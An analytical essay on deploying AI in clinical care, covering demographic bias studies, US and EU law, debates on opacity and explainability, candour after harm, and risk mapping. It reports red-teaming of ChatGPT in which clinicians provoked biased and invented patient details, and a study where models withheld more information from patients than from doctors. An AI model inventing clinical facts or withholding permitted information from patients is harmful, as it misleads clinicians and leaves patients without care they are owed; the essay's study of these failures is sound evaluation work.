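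UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* describes a larger 2025 experiment in which researchers analysed more than 1.7 million language model answers about patients who had the same conditions but differed in race, gender, income or housing. The models were much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, even when these were clinically unnecessary. Patients labelled as high-income were far more likely to be offered advanced scans than those labelled as low-income. The pattern did not match what doctors would recommend. Some of the recommendations were over-treatment, which a test that counted only missed emergencies would have recorded as safe.

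Differences in accuracy between groups can depend on how people prompt a model. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* describes a test of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 diagnostic cases, each in eight versions by race and sex, with 123,552 responses in all. With a basic prompt, the researchers found ten statistically significant differences between groups, and in four of them the models were less accurate for Black patients. When the researchers told the models to reason step by step, they found no significant differences, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. This may overstate the improvement, since some differences could have narrowly missed significance. Still, a hospital that tests a model with one prompt and uses it with another may misjudge the model's bias.

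Models can show bias in more ways when they write open-ended text. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tried to provoke bad answers from three versions of ChatGPT. The researchers later tried the same prompts on a fourth, GPT-4o. Across the four versions, 303 of the 1,504 responses were inappropriate, and 101 of those (about 7% of all responses) showed bias. When asked to write up a patient's current illness, one model gave an invented White patient a supportive family, a teaching job and a love of gardening, while it described an invented Black patient as divorced, living alone and having strained relations with his family. Because the participants were trying to provoke such answers, 7% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use, but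 invented details like these could influence every clinician who later reads the record.

None of these results shows whether the models are more biased than the clinicians they might replace or assist. To find out, researchers would have to give clinicians the same cases. Goh and colleagues did something close to this with 50 American physicians, who watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman. The physicians made their decisions, read advice from GPT-4 and could then revise them. Their accuracy improved with the advice, which did not introduce or worsen differences by the patient's race or sex. With only 50 physicians and one case, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. A hospital choosing a triage model today would need a larger experiment with its own nurses and the model it plans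 to buy.

Tests that change the patient's identity also miss some kinds of bias. The spending-based software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so it would have passed.

### What US and EU law requires

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals. A 2024 federal rule under that section extends the ban to discrimination through decision-support tools, including AI. From 1 May 2025, it required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A search based on inputs could miss the racial bias in the spending-based software. That software used age and sex but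 not race, so a hospital could have listed it and checked only those two inputs. The general ban would still apply to the racial bias.

Enforcement may be weaker than the text suggests. Most bias in algorithms is unintended, and an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintended disparities. Bellibatlu and colleagues point to another 2024 rule, HTI-1, which requires decision-support tools to show clinicians their inputs, logic and performance for different groups. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing much of that disclosure.

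A 2000 EU directive bans racial and ethnic discrimination in healthcare. The ban covers apparently neutral practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to use data that represent the intended patients sufficiently well, examine the data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct those biases. The EU has postponed these duties along with the accuracy duty.

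Neither legal system sets a permitted gap between groups, so a hospital choosing between Systems 1 and 2 would have no legal limit to apply. The law is more likely to affect selective deployment. Vandersluis and Savulescu warn that rules on protected characteristics may push developers to release a system to everyone or to no one, even where a selective release would do less harm. Withholding a skin app from Black patients is an explicit racial distinction, which is generally harder to defend in court than an unintended difference in accuracy. It would probably be safer legally to use a filter that sends a dermatologist any image the model cannot read reliably, whatever the patient's race, provided the filter itself works on dark skin.

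## How much opacity to accept

Doctors using the software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied saw a risk score and had little chance of noticing that it predicted healthcare costs instead of illness. One clear sentence from the manufacturer explaining this would have helped them more than the full source code. How much opacity a hospital should accept therefore depends on what information different people need.

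### Four kinds of opacity

People use the word "opacity" for several problems that have different remedies. All of them could arise on the chest-pain line.

| Kind | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Secret design | The manufacturer knows how the tool weighs symptoms but won't say | Disclosure, at least to regulators |
| Uninterpretable model | Even the manufacturer can't say why certain answers produce a low score | A simpler model, or more testing |
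| Unjustified output | The nurse sees "not an emergency" and has no good reason to believe it | Evidence about the tool and this caller |
| Uncontestable decision | The tool refuses a caller an ambulance and he has nobody to appeal to | A person with the power to change the decision |

Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to fix, but publishing everything has drawbacks. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, lists several, including lost privacy when training data become public, lost competitive advantage, and people gaming the system. For example, callers who learned that a particular phrase always brings an ambulance might use it whether or not it was true. De Laat concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies should normally see everything. Drug regulation already works roughly like this, since regulators examine details that most doctors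 never read. But Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points out that doctors can rely on a drug having met clear standards of safety and efficacy, and argues that the European and British approval marks for devices do not yet give the same assurance about AI.

A model can be impossible to interpret even when its design is public. In deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs match known answers, so nobody writes the rules. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, imagine an image-recognition network with 1,200 inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₁₂₀₀, each giving the colour of a pixel. The network might rely on a combination such as *x*₁⁷ × (1/*x*₂³) × *x*₄ × ∛*x*₅, which people can calculate without being able to say what it means.

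Medicine has long accepted drugs that work for unknown reasons. As *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* recounts, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. The comparison with AI is good but imperfect, because a doctor who prescribes lithium can usually say why she chose it for this patient, even though she doesn't know what it does in the brain. With an opaque diagnostic tool, nobody understands the reasoning about the patient.

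An output can be justified without being explained. If a tool has done well in trials on similar callers, a nurse has good reason to follow it even though she doesn't understand it. She has little reason to follow even a simple published formula if its developers never tested it on people like her caller.

Clinicians' accounts of their own reasoning are also a weak standard for comparison. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that people are often mistaken about why they made a decision and invent reasons afterwards. A nurse might sincerely say she sent an ambulance because the caller was breathless, when in fact his age had swayed her.

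Finally, an explanation does not by itself let a patient challenge a decision. *Let Me Take Over* makes this point about automated decisions in general, and adds that a contested decision must be shown to be both correct and permissible, which requires looking beyond the software. Suppose a caller learns that the tool put his risk at 0.8% and that the service sends ambulances only above 1%. That explanation is complete, but it is of little use to him unless he can correct a wrong answer, speak to a nurse or dispute the 1% threshold.

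### London's case for proven accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for accepting opaque models in 2019. He begins by observing that explanation is a good sign of expertise only in some fields. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the relevant forces very well. Medical theories are much less reliable. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, even though someone had a reason to expect each to work. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials later showed that this belief was false.

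London concludes that careful testing should count for more than an account of how something works. If an opaque model diagnoses more accurately than the alternatives, doctors have the same kind of reason to use it as they have to prescribe lithium, whose mechanism is still uncertain. He wants regulators to restrict each model to tasks for which tests have established its accuracy. He also wants prospective trials against standard care before adoption, and audits afterwards. He rejects a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones, which he calls "a lethal prejudice" unless patients get some benefit that makes up for the added risk.

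On the chest-pain line, that preference could lead to more deaths. Suppose the opaque tool finds 88% of heart attacks and an interpretable one finds 84%, with the same number of false alarms. Under the earlier assumptions, the interpretable tool misses 800 heart attacks per 100,000 calls instead of 600, which leads to 16 preventable deaths instead of 12. Anyone who insists on the interpretable tool should be able to explain what benefit justifies the four additional deaths.

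Accepting opacity may be unnecessary, because an interpretable tool may be just as accurate. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She argues that simpler models can match deep networks when the data consist of meaningful items such as age, blood pressure and test results, as medical data often do. Rudin would allow a black box in high-stakes decisions only if nobody can build an interpretable model that does as well. Asking manufacturers to meet this condition seems reasonable, and it is compatible with London's argument, since he objects only to losing accuracy.

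*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* also objects that accurate software does not necessarily lead to better care, because clinicians may ignore a tool they don't understand. Suppose that nurses, who find 80% of heart attacks on their own, always follow the interpretable tool but follow the opaque one in only half of calls, chosen more or less at random. The line then finds 84% of heart attacks with either tool, and if nurses followed the opaque one any less often, the interpretable tool would save more lives. This objection is a good reason to run trials with real staff, but it doesn't apply where the software acts alone.

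Undetected errors are a more serious problem for London's argument. In a well-known case, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The prediction was correct for the care they had received, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the scores to decide who needed intensive care would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients to an ordinary ward. The researchers preferred a less accurate model because they could see and correct how it handled asthma.

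London replies that the network was accurate at predicting deaths under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. He is right, but a test on past records would have made the network look excellent, and a trial that used its scores to assign beds might have revealed the problem only after harming people. Seeing how the model treats asthma is a much cheaper and safer way to find such a mistake. Developers therefore have a strong reason to examine what a model has learned before they let it influence treatment, though it does not follow that every model must be interpretable.

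Another objection is that opacity can hide a conflict between a tool's aim and the patient's values. A tool that recommends the cancer treatment with the longest expected survival may be wrong for someone who would rather have fewer months at home than more in hospital. If she and her doctor don't know what the tool maximises, they can't allow for this. The objection is strong for recommendations but much weaker for diagnoses, since whether a bone is broken doesn't depend on what the patient wants. It also calls for only a little transparency. The patient needs to know the aim of the recommendation and her alternatives, and a manufacturer can state both even if nobody can interpret the model.

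Accountability is harder to secure on London's view. Auditors can show that a model is safe enough overall, but a bereaved family wants to know why it failed one person. Holm (2023) defends the Explanation View, which holds that clinicians must have access to an explanation of why the system produced an output, against the Validation View, which holds that validation is sufficient. Whether doctors themselves meet the Explanation View's standard is a separate debate.

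### Must software explain itself better than doctors do?

Zerilli and colleagues think that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. They argue that people justify decisions with practical reasons, usually in a few sentences about the factors that mattered most. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three levels of explanation. If Mary stays at home on Saturday, her behaviour has a physical explanation in terms of molecules and a "design" explanation in terms of how her brain works, but people would actually explain it by saying that she is saving for a house. Dennett calls this last level the intentional stance because it refers to what someone believes and wants.

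Zerilli and colleagues argue that since we don't demand brain scans from judges or doctors, we shouldn't demand the equivalent from software. They think it should be enough to say which factors influenced the output and what would have changed it. In 2018, a House of Lords committee wanted to delay the use of systems such as deep neural networks in decisions that could substantially affect someone's life until the systems could give "a full and satisfactory explanation". Zerilli and colleagues criticise this position because human decision-makers couldn't meet that standard either.

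Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for AI with two arguments. The first uses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stability software, which pushed the nose down. On the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This description is true in a sense but useless for preventing another crash. Investigators needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Software is much easier to inspect and change than a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold that engineers bear more responsibility for what it does.

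Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some models are "proper black boxes", which nobody can explain in terms of beliefs and reasons. If a network relies on the strange combination of pixels described earlier, no ordinary belief corresponds to that combination. Software can generate a plausible approximation of an explanation, but nobody can check whether it is faithful. The two conclude that people must rely on explanations of the model's design instead.

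The argument from the crash is a convincing reason for manufacturers to keep their systems open to investigation after a failure, but it doesn't show that every patient should get a technical explanation. The argument from black boxes is weaker in medicine, because a description of a network's layers and training data would not help a nurse decide whether to trust its output about a caller.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues for holding AI to a higher standard of explanation than people because its errors are unfamiliar. Human thought is opaque too, but in ways that are fairly stable and similar from person to person, whereas AI systems differ greatly from one another, change quickly and may discriminate in new ways that are harder to find. This is a sound reason to look harder for unexpected errors, but explanations are only one way to find them. The concern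 also weakens as a hospital gains experience with a particular model, and returns when the manufacturer updates it.

### Explanation relative to current practice

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, take a position between these camps. They reject "absolute explainability", the view that AI must be explainable no matter what, and propose comparing AI's explainability with how well doctors explain their decisions now. Ideally, a doctor would reason from known causes to a diagnosis, but real doctors are short of time and rely on heuristics, shortcuts that use only some of the available information. A doctor who has used one can explain why she looked for certain signs, but often can't give a full argument for her diagnosis.

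Kempt and colleagues nevertheless see a difference that justifies asking somewhat more of AI. A doctor chooses a heuristic and can abandon it if the result looks wrong, which is partly why she can take responsibility for it. She has no such control over the steps inside an AI system. They propose to deal with this mainly when regulators certify the system, just as regulators approve drugs based more on their observed effects than on their chemistry. Doctors and patients would then need only clear information about reliability and risks, like a drug's package insert, and outputs they can interpret for the case at hand.

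*Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare* (Kempt, Freyer and Nagel, 2022) scrutinises the tendency to lower standards in particular settings and defends an ambitious standard of explainability that is relative to local conditions. A relative standard is probably the most workable position in the debate, because it treats explanation as one more thing to compare with existing care. But if current explanations are poor, as they are on many telephone lines, software can easily meet it. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel also say that nobody would want to certify an AI that cannot be claimed to be better than people. That requirement is too strict for a tool that is about as accurate as a nurse and answers 40 minutes sooner.

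### Berz's two stages

Berz uses these questions to develop a proposal for English negligence law. Under two leading cases, from 1957 and 1997, a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of medical opinion, provided that opinion withstands logical scrutiny. Berz asks when the law should require a doctor to use an AI tool and when it should require her to follow its recommendations, two duties that would each need a different kind of transparency.

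| | Before adoption | With each output |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Intended scope, source of the data, known limits | Main features behind the estimate, its uncertainty, whether the patient resembles the training data |
| Main users | Hospitals and clinicians deciding whether to use the tool | The clinician treating the patient |
| Legal role | A condition of any duty to use the tool | A condition of any duty to follow its output |

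Either duty would arise only if a more accurate tool also had regulatory approval and the endorsement of a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the British health service. A doctor who didn't use such a tool would then have to explain why. She could say that it was unavailable, that the patient refused or that the case was outside its scope, but "mere unease" would not be enough.

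Berz also considers a doctor who follows a wrong output. Suppose a tool fails to flag a brain tumour, the doctor investigates no further, and the delay causes irreversible harm. If NICE had recommended the tool, her reliance on it would be reasonable at first sight. It might not be if the patient's symptoms suggested a tumour, or if an error could have severe consequences and the tool gave no discernible reason for its output. She could reasonably rely on an inscrutable output if an examination, scan or blood test had independently confirmed it.

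The proposal also affects what happens in court. English judges can draw conclusions against a party who should have kept evidence and did not. In one case, the court viewed a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had not carried out required noise assessments. Berz argues that judges could treat a hospital similarly if it fails to record what its AI produced and how staff responded. They would be less likely to do so where nobody had a duty to keep the record, as another court found about a missing call log.

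Separating the two stages is useful because institutions carry most of the burden of the first, and they have the time and expertise that a doctor on a ward lacks. The second stage is more questionable. Berz suggests displaying the factors behind an estimate or highlighting the parts of an image that influenced it, but this helps only if the display accurately reflects how the model works and clinicians use it well.

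### Telling the truth after harm

*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) argues that opacity can stop clinicians from explaining a harmful mistake to the patient. British healthcare providers have a legal duty of candour. After a serious safety incident, they must give the patient an account of the known facts and apologise.

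Ibrahim and Hudson illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical case. A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department, tired and slightly confused. An AI triage system rates her risk of sepsis as low, so senior doctors see other patients first, and hours later she goes into septic shock. Investigators learn that she takes beta-blockers, which had slowed her heart, and that the model gives a lot of weight to a fast heartbeat. They can't find out why it gave her confusion so little weight, and the manufacturer refuses to disclose how the model works.

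Doctors are often uncertain why something went wrong, and the duty doesn't require them to know everything. Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish this ordinary uncertainty from "structural opacity", which comes from the system's design and prevents a meaningful explanation. They say such an explanation should cover the main clinical features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the model's known reliability for similar patients. They conclude that using an uninterpretable system in high-risk care is presumptively wrong if it foreseeably prevents clinicians from justifying decisions to patients. They would allow opacity in software that predicts missed appointments and demand the most explanation in emergency triage.

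The argument is stronger against secrecy than against uninterpretable models. A hospital can, and probably should, refuse to buy a triage system unless the manufacturer agrees to help investigate incidents. If the model is uninterpretable, the hospital could still truthfully tell the woman that the software had underestimated her risk and that staff had relied on it. It could also tell her how often the software makes such mistakes, and that nobody knows exactly why it made this one. That account would be incomplete but candid, whereas a doctor who had made the same mistake might give a fuller explanation that was partly wrong.

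Software also has an advantage in investigations. If the hospital has kept the version it used and the woman's data, it can run the case again with a faster heartbeat or without the confusion and see whether the rating changes. This wouldn't reveal everything about the model, but nobody can test a doctor's memory this way. A duty to preserve versions and inputs would therefore achieve much of what Ibrahim and Hudson want without excluding a more accurate model.

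### Do explanations help clinicians catch mistakes?

Several of these proposals assume that explanations help clinicians spot wrong outputs. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment with 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read short cases of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some saw only an AI model's predictions, while others also saw heat maps of the chest X-ray areas that influenced the model. In some cases, the researchers used deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

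| | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 percentage points of accuracy lost to the biased models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The maps sometimes highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which could have exposed the bias, but most clinicians did not correct for it. The experiment used written cases and tested one kind of explanation, so it doesn't rule out that better explanations would work.

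There is some evidence that explanations might help clinicians judge more accurately. In a 2025 experiment by Chanda and colleagues, 76 dermatologists judged images of moles and melanomas with two kinds of AI support. Averaged over all the images, they were 2.8 percentage points more accurate when the AI explained itself in dermatological terms than when it gave only a diagnosis. But explanations can raise average accuracy by making clinicians more willing to accept correct outputs. A hospital that wants explanations as a safeguard needs to know how often they lead clinicians to reject incorrect outputs.

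There are good reasons to expect clinicians to judge AI advice badly, even when it comes with an explanation. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* notes that highlighting part of a breast scan gives a doctor who disagrees with the model little reason to change her mind, since it shows where the model found something without showing that the finding is right. Many explanations also come from a second program that approximates the model, and Ibrahim and Hudson warn that these can be unstable, unfaithful or open to manipulation, and can give clinicians a false sense of security. Time pressure adds to the problem. Ibrahim and Hudson also cite a pathology experiment in which trained experts sometimes abandoned their own correct assessments for wrong AI advice.

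A manufacturer who offers explanations as a safety measure should have to test whether they help clinicians catch wrong outputs. In a simple test, clinicians would see a mixture of right and wrong outputs, with and without explanations, and researchers would count how many wrong outputs the clinicians rejected in each case. If explanations don't raise that number, the hospital should not accept a less accurate model to get them.

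### An image reader and an organ-allocation score

The case for accepting opacity is strongest when people can find out whether an output was right. Two imaginary systems that are equally hard to interpret could differ in this respect. One marks suspected cancers on scans. The other decides which patient on a waiting list gets a donated liver by predicting who will gain the most years of life from it.

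| | Image reader | Organ-allocation score |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check a single output? | Usually, by biopsy or a later scan | No, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise |
| Can staff correct an error in time? | Often | Rarely, once another patient has the liver |
| Does the output depend on a value judgement? | Only in where the threshold lies | Yes, about whose claim is strongest |
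| Can the patient get a second opinion? | Yes, from a radiologist | Not on the ranking itself |

A hospital could reasonably use the image reader without understanding it. A biopsy tests each suspected cancer before anyone starts treatment, which is the kind of independent confirmation Berz has in mind. The scans the image reader clears need more care, because patients with clear scans don't normally get a biopsy. The hospital would have to follow up those patients, as the Swedish breast screening trial did when it counted cancers that appeared between rounds. It would also need to know the image reader's scope and its accuracy for different groups, but heat maps would be optional.

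The liver score is harder to check against outcomes, because if one patient gets the liver and another dies waiting, nobody can learn how long the second would have lived with it. Researchers could randomly assign regions to the old or new rules and compare total survival. This would show whether the score saves lives overall, but not whether it ranked a particular patient correctly. Counting years gained also tends to favour younger patients, and people can't debate whether that is fair unless they know the score does this.

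Adopting the opaque liver score would also take away a check that patients now have. American transplant services have for many years ranked liver patients largely by a published formula based on a few blood tests, so a patient can check her inputs and her doctor can recalculate the result. A service should not give that up for a small or unproven gain in survival. If a good trial showed that the opaque score saved many more lives, London's argument would apply fully. The service would then need at least to publish what the score aims to maximise, let patients correct their data, and let an independent panel review a ranking before the liver goes to someone else.

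The chest-pain tool falls between these two, and its exact position depends on what else the service does. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not for all medical AI that lacks explanations. If the tool ends calls by itself and nobody follows up, a mistake may go unnoticed until the caller's heart stops. If a nurse rings him back within the hour and he can ask for her at any time, the service can catch some of the tool's mistakes and he can contest its decision, even though neither he nor the nurse knows how the tool reached it.

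## Finding the harms of a particular use

The same chest-pain tool is safer when a nurse calls people back than when it ends calls on its own. A hospital therefore cannot use test scores to determine which harms a model will cause, and has to work them out for its intended use. It can record them in a risk map, which lists each harm the use could cause, how it could happen, who it could affect, how likely and severe it is, and the safeguards against it.

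### How to draw a risk map

1. **Fix the intended purpose.** Include whether the software will inform, recommend or act.
2. **Describe current care step by step.** Record what staff actually do, which may differ from the protocol.
3. **Mark what the AI adds, removes or changes.** Include the informal checks that disappear along with a task.
4. **Trace each hazard to a harm.** Write out every link in between.
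5. **Name the people at risk and the people who could catch the error.** Note how much time they would have and what they would need to see.
6. **List the existing harms that would disappear.** Without these, the map shows the tool's risk but not its marginal risk.

Describing current care usually takes the most work, because many safeguards aren't written into any protocol. For example, a junior doctor has to reread the chart to write the discharge summary, the letter that tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. While rereading, she sometimes notices that nobody restarted a blood-thinning drug after surgery. If software drafts the letter, she may no longer reread the chart, and the hospital would then lose this check without realizing it.

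The team can find hazards more easily by working both forward from the AI's outputs and backward from possible harms. It asks what would happen if each output were wrong, missing, late or about another patient. It also starts with a harm, such as a death at home from a heart attack, and asks what could allow it. Working backward makes omissions easier to find, because a missing warning leaves no false sentence to notice.

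It also helps to look for hazards outside the software. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks by whether they come from the AI system, the clinician using it or the institution deploying it. A good model can still harm patients if a surgeon notices only the outputs that support her first guess, or if departments buy AI separately and nobody has an overall view of the risks.

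The existing harms can be large. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits to Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, where clinicians used an early version of AI Consult. The physicians found safety concerns in 547 (37%) of the notes that clinicians had written before they saw any advice. But in a map of harms, only those the tool is likely to prevent should count in its favor. Here, the advice removed or reduced a risk in 118 visits.

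### One false statement in three uses

The reviewers also found invented or inaccurate content in 50 of the AI's 1,469 responses. In one, the AI stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the clinician's note did not mention hydration. If a language model made the same statement about a small child with vomiting and diarrhoea who is, or recently was, seriously dehydrated, the harm would depend on what the hospital uses the model for.

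| | Drafting discharge summaries | Sorting emergency patients | Advising parents at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | A doctor writes the letter from the chart | A nurse looks at the child and asks questions | A parent rings a nurse or decides alone |
| Effect of the false statement | The family doctor doesn't learn how ill the child was | The child joins the slower queue | The parent waits until morning |
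| Likely harm | Weaker follow-up | Hours without fluids, possibly shock | Shock or death before anyone examines the child |
| Time to correct it | Days or weeks | Minutes to hours | Hours |
| Who could catch it | The doctor who signs, the family doctor, the parent | The nurse, other staff, the parent | Only the parent |
| Existing harm that could disappear | Late or missing letters | Long waits before assessment | No advice at night |

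Some invented numbers illustrate how much the safeguards matter. Suppose the model wrongly describes 100 seriously dehydrated children in the emergency department and another 100 at home. If nurses notice 90 of the mistakes and parents notice 50, then 10 children go untreated in hospital and 50 at home. If a tenth of the untreated children suffer serious harm, one child is harmed in hospital and five at home. A hospital could lose most of that advantage if it let the software sort children before any nurse saw them, even though the model would be no less accurate.

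Drafting letters is not always the safest of the three uses. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a model that invents a "history of cardiac arrhythmia", an abnormal heart rhythm, when it summarises a patient's tests before surgery. At home, that mistake might cause an unnecessary trip to a doctor. In a discharge summary, it could stay on the record for years, and each new doctor might copy it from the last. A map therefore needs to cover several kinds of false statement for each use.

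Home advice looks the most dangerous in the table, but it could also help the most people, since some parents have nobody to ask. Whether it helps depends on the parents as well as the model. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which language models on their own identified the patient's condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who used them did no better than people who didn't. A hospital should therefore test home advice with ordinary parents typing the questions.

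### Hazards that come with the model

Some hazards are present whatever the model is used for, and the most familiar is invented facts. In 14 of the 50 inaccurate responses in the Kenyan records, the AI misread a drug name or an abbreviation. For example, a clinician wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the AI took it to mean female genital circumcision. A clinician would probably notice that mistake, but plausible inventions are harder to spot. In the red-teaming study by Chang and colleagues, participants tried to provoke bad answers from ChatGPT. One user asked GPT-4 to fill in the blanks in a note about a woman with breathing difficulty, and it wrote that she had no chest pain, cough or fever, although it had no information about those symptoms. In an emergency department, that sentence could lower her priority for treatment.

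An AI may cause more harm by leaving out something important than by making something up. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 100 cases based on real requests by primary care doctors for specialist advice. Physicians, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, so the test could count both harmful recommendations and failures to recommend something important. Depending on the model, potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of these errors were omissions, which a test that looked only for false or dangerous statements would have missed.

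The exact rates are less certain, because the automated scoring often counted an action as missing when a response only implied it. Wu and colleagues also calculated the harm of doing nothing, which was potentially severe in 37% of cases. Every model did better than that, but doing nothing is the right comparison only for patients who can't get specialist advice.

Who is asking can also affect what a model leaves out. In one of Gringras's test cases, a patient has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years, has ten days of pills left and must wait six weeks for a new psychiatrist. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus gave a schedule for reducing the dose in all five replies to a psychiatrist but in none of the five to the patient. Leaving it out for the patient was perhaps defensible, because ten days is too short for a safe reduction and the replies did explain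 how to seek an emergency prescription.

Across 22 pairs of cases, however, all five models that Gringras could compare left out more when the patient asked than when a doctor did. The difference was small, averaging 0.22 on a 0-to-4 scale by the main scoring method. Gringras also chose cases in which caution and helpfulness conflict, and the paired questions differed in more than who was asking. Still, a hospital that has tested a model only on doctors' questions should not assume that patients will get the same information.

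Models can also give unstable answers. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each case, changing details that specialists had agreed should not affect the advice, such as an unrelated item in the medical history. Every model did worse on the variants. Two patients with the same problem may therefore get different advice because one mentioned an old knee operation. In triage, this could send one home and the other to hospital. A test that uses only one version of each case would not reveal the problem.

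Drift is a change in a system's performance over time, which happens because the manufacturer updates the model or because patients and medical practice change. Chang and colleagues found that inappropriate responses fell from 25.8% with GPT-3.5 to 16.5% with GPT-4. But for 81 of the 376 prompts (21.5%), GPT-3.5 answered appropriately and a later version did not. Each version answered each prompt only once, so some of these reversals may have occurred because the same version can answer differently each time, not because of a lasting change. A better average does not guarantee that an update is safe for a particular task.

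### What the purpose and the replaced practice add

The purpose of an AI system determines how soon an error causes harm and whether anyone can undo it. A safeguard can prevent the harm only if it catches the error in time. A weekly audit can correct discharge summaries before many family doctors act on them, but it cannot help a child who needed fluids on Monday night. The harm from a needless blood test is soon over, while an unnecessary operation or a missed stroke can disable someone for life.

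The tasks where a model makes the most errors may not be the most dangerous. In their red-teaming study, Chang and colleagues judged 22.7% of text summaries inappropriate, compared with 16.1% of treatment plans. But 7.4% of the treatment plans could have harmed someone who followed them, compared with 4.7% of the summaries. This is only weak evidence because few responses were potentially harmful (33 treatment plans and 8 summaries), though one would expect treatment plans to be more dangerous because people act on them directly.

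The practice the AI replaces may have included safeguards that nobody thinks of as part of the task. When two radiologists read every mammogram, the second can catch a cancer that the first missed. She may also notice that the image is blurred, that it belongs to another woman or that there is a swollen gland at its edge. Software that detects breast cancers as well as she does may not notice any of these other problems. The map should list everything the second reader does and state who will do each of those things once the software replaces her.

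The remaining radiologist's reading may also be less useful than before. If she sees the AI's marks before making up her mind, her judgement is no longer independent, and she can repeat the AI's mistakes.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

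The experiment shows that even experts are a weak safeguard when they trust the system. It does not show how often radiologists are misled in practice, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept. A map that lists "the radiologist" as the person who will catch errors should therefore include an estimate of how many she will catch. The task also matters because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. A doctor can compare a drug dose with a reference table in seconds, but to check that a summary leaves nothing out, she has to read the whole chart.

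Over-reliance also occurred in the Kenyan clinics. Agweyu and colleagues found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the AI's responses, and in 67 of these cases (58%) the clinician's final notes at least partly reflected the harmful advice. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had been harmed as a result. Clinicians did not always follow the AI, and in 62% of all visits they changed nothing. Wu and colleagues saw similar neglect of good advice in a randomised study of 101 American physicians, whose plans improved with access to AI but often left out its appropriate recommendations. Telling clinicians to trust the software less would reduce over-reliance but lead them to ignore more good advice, so they need help telling good advice from bad.

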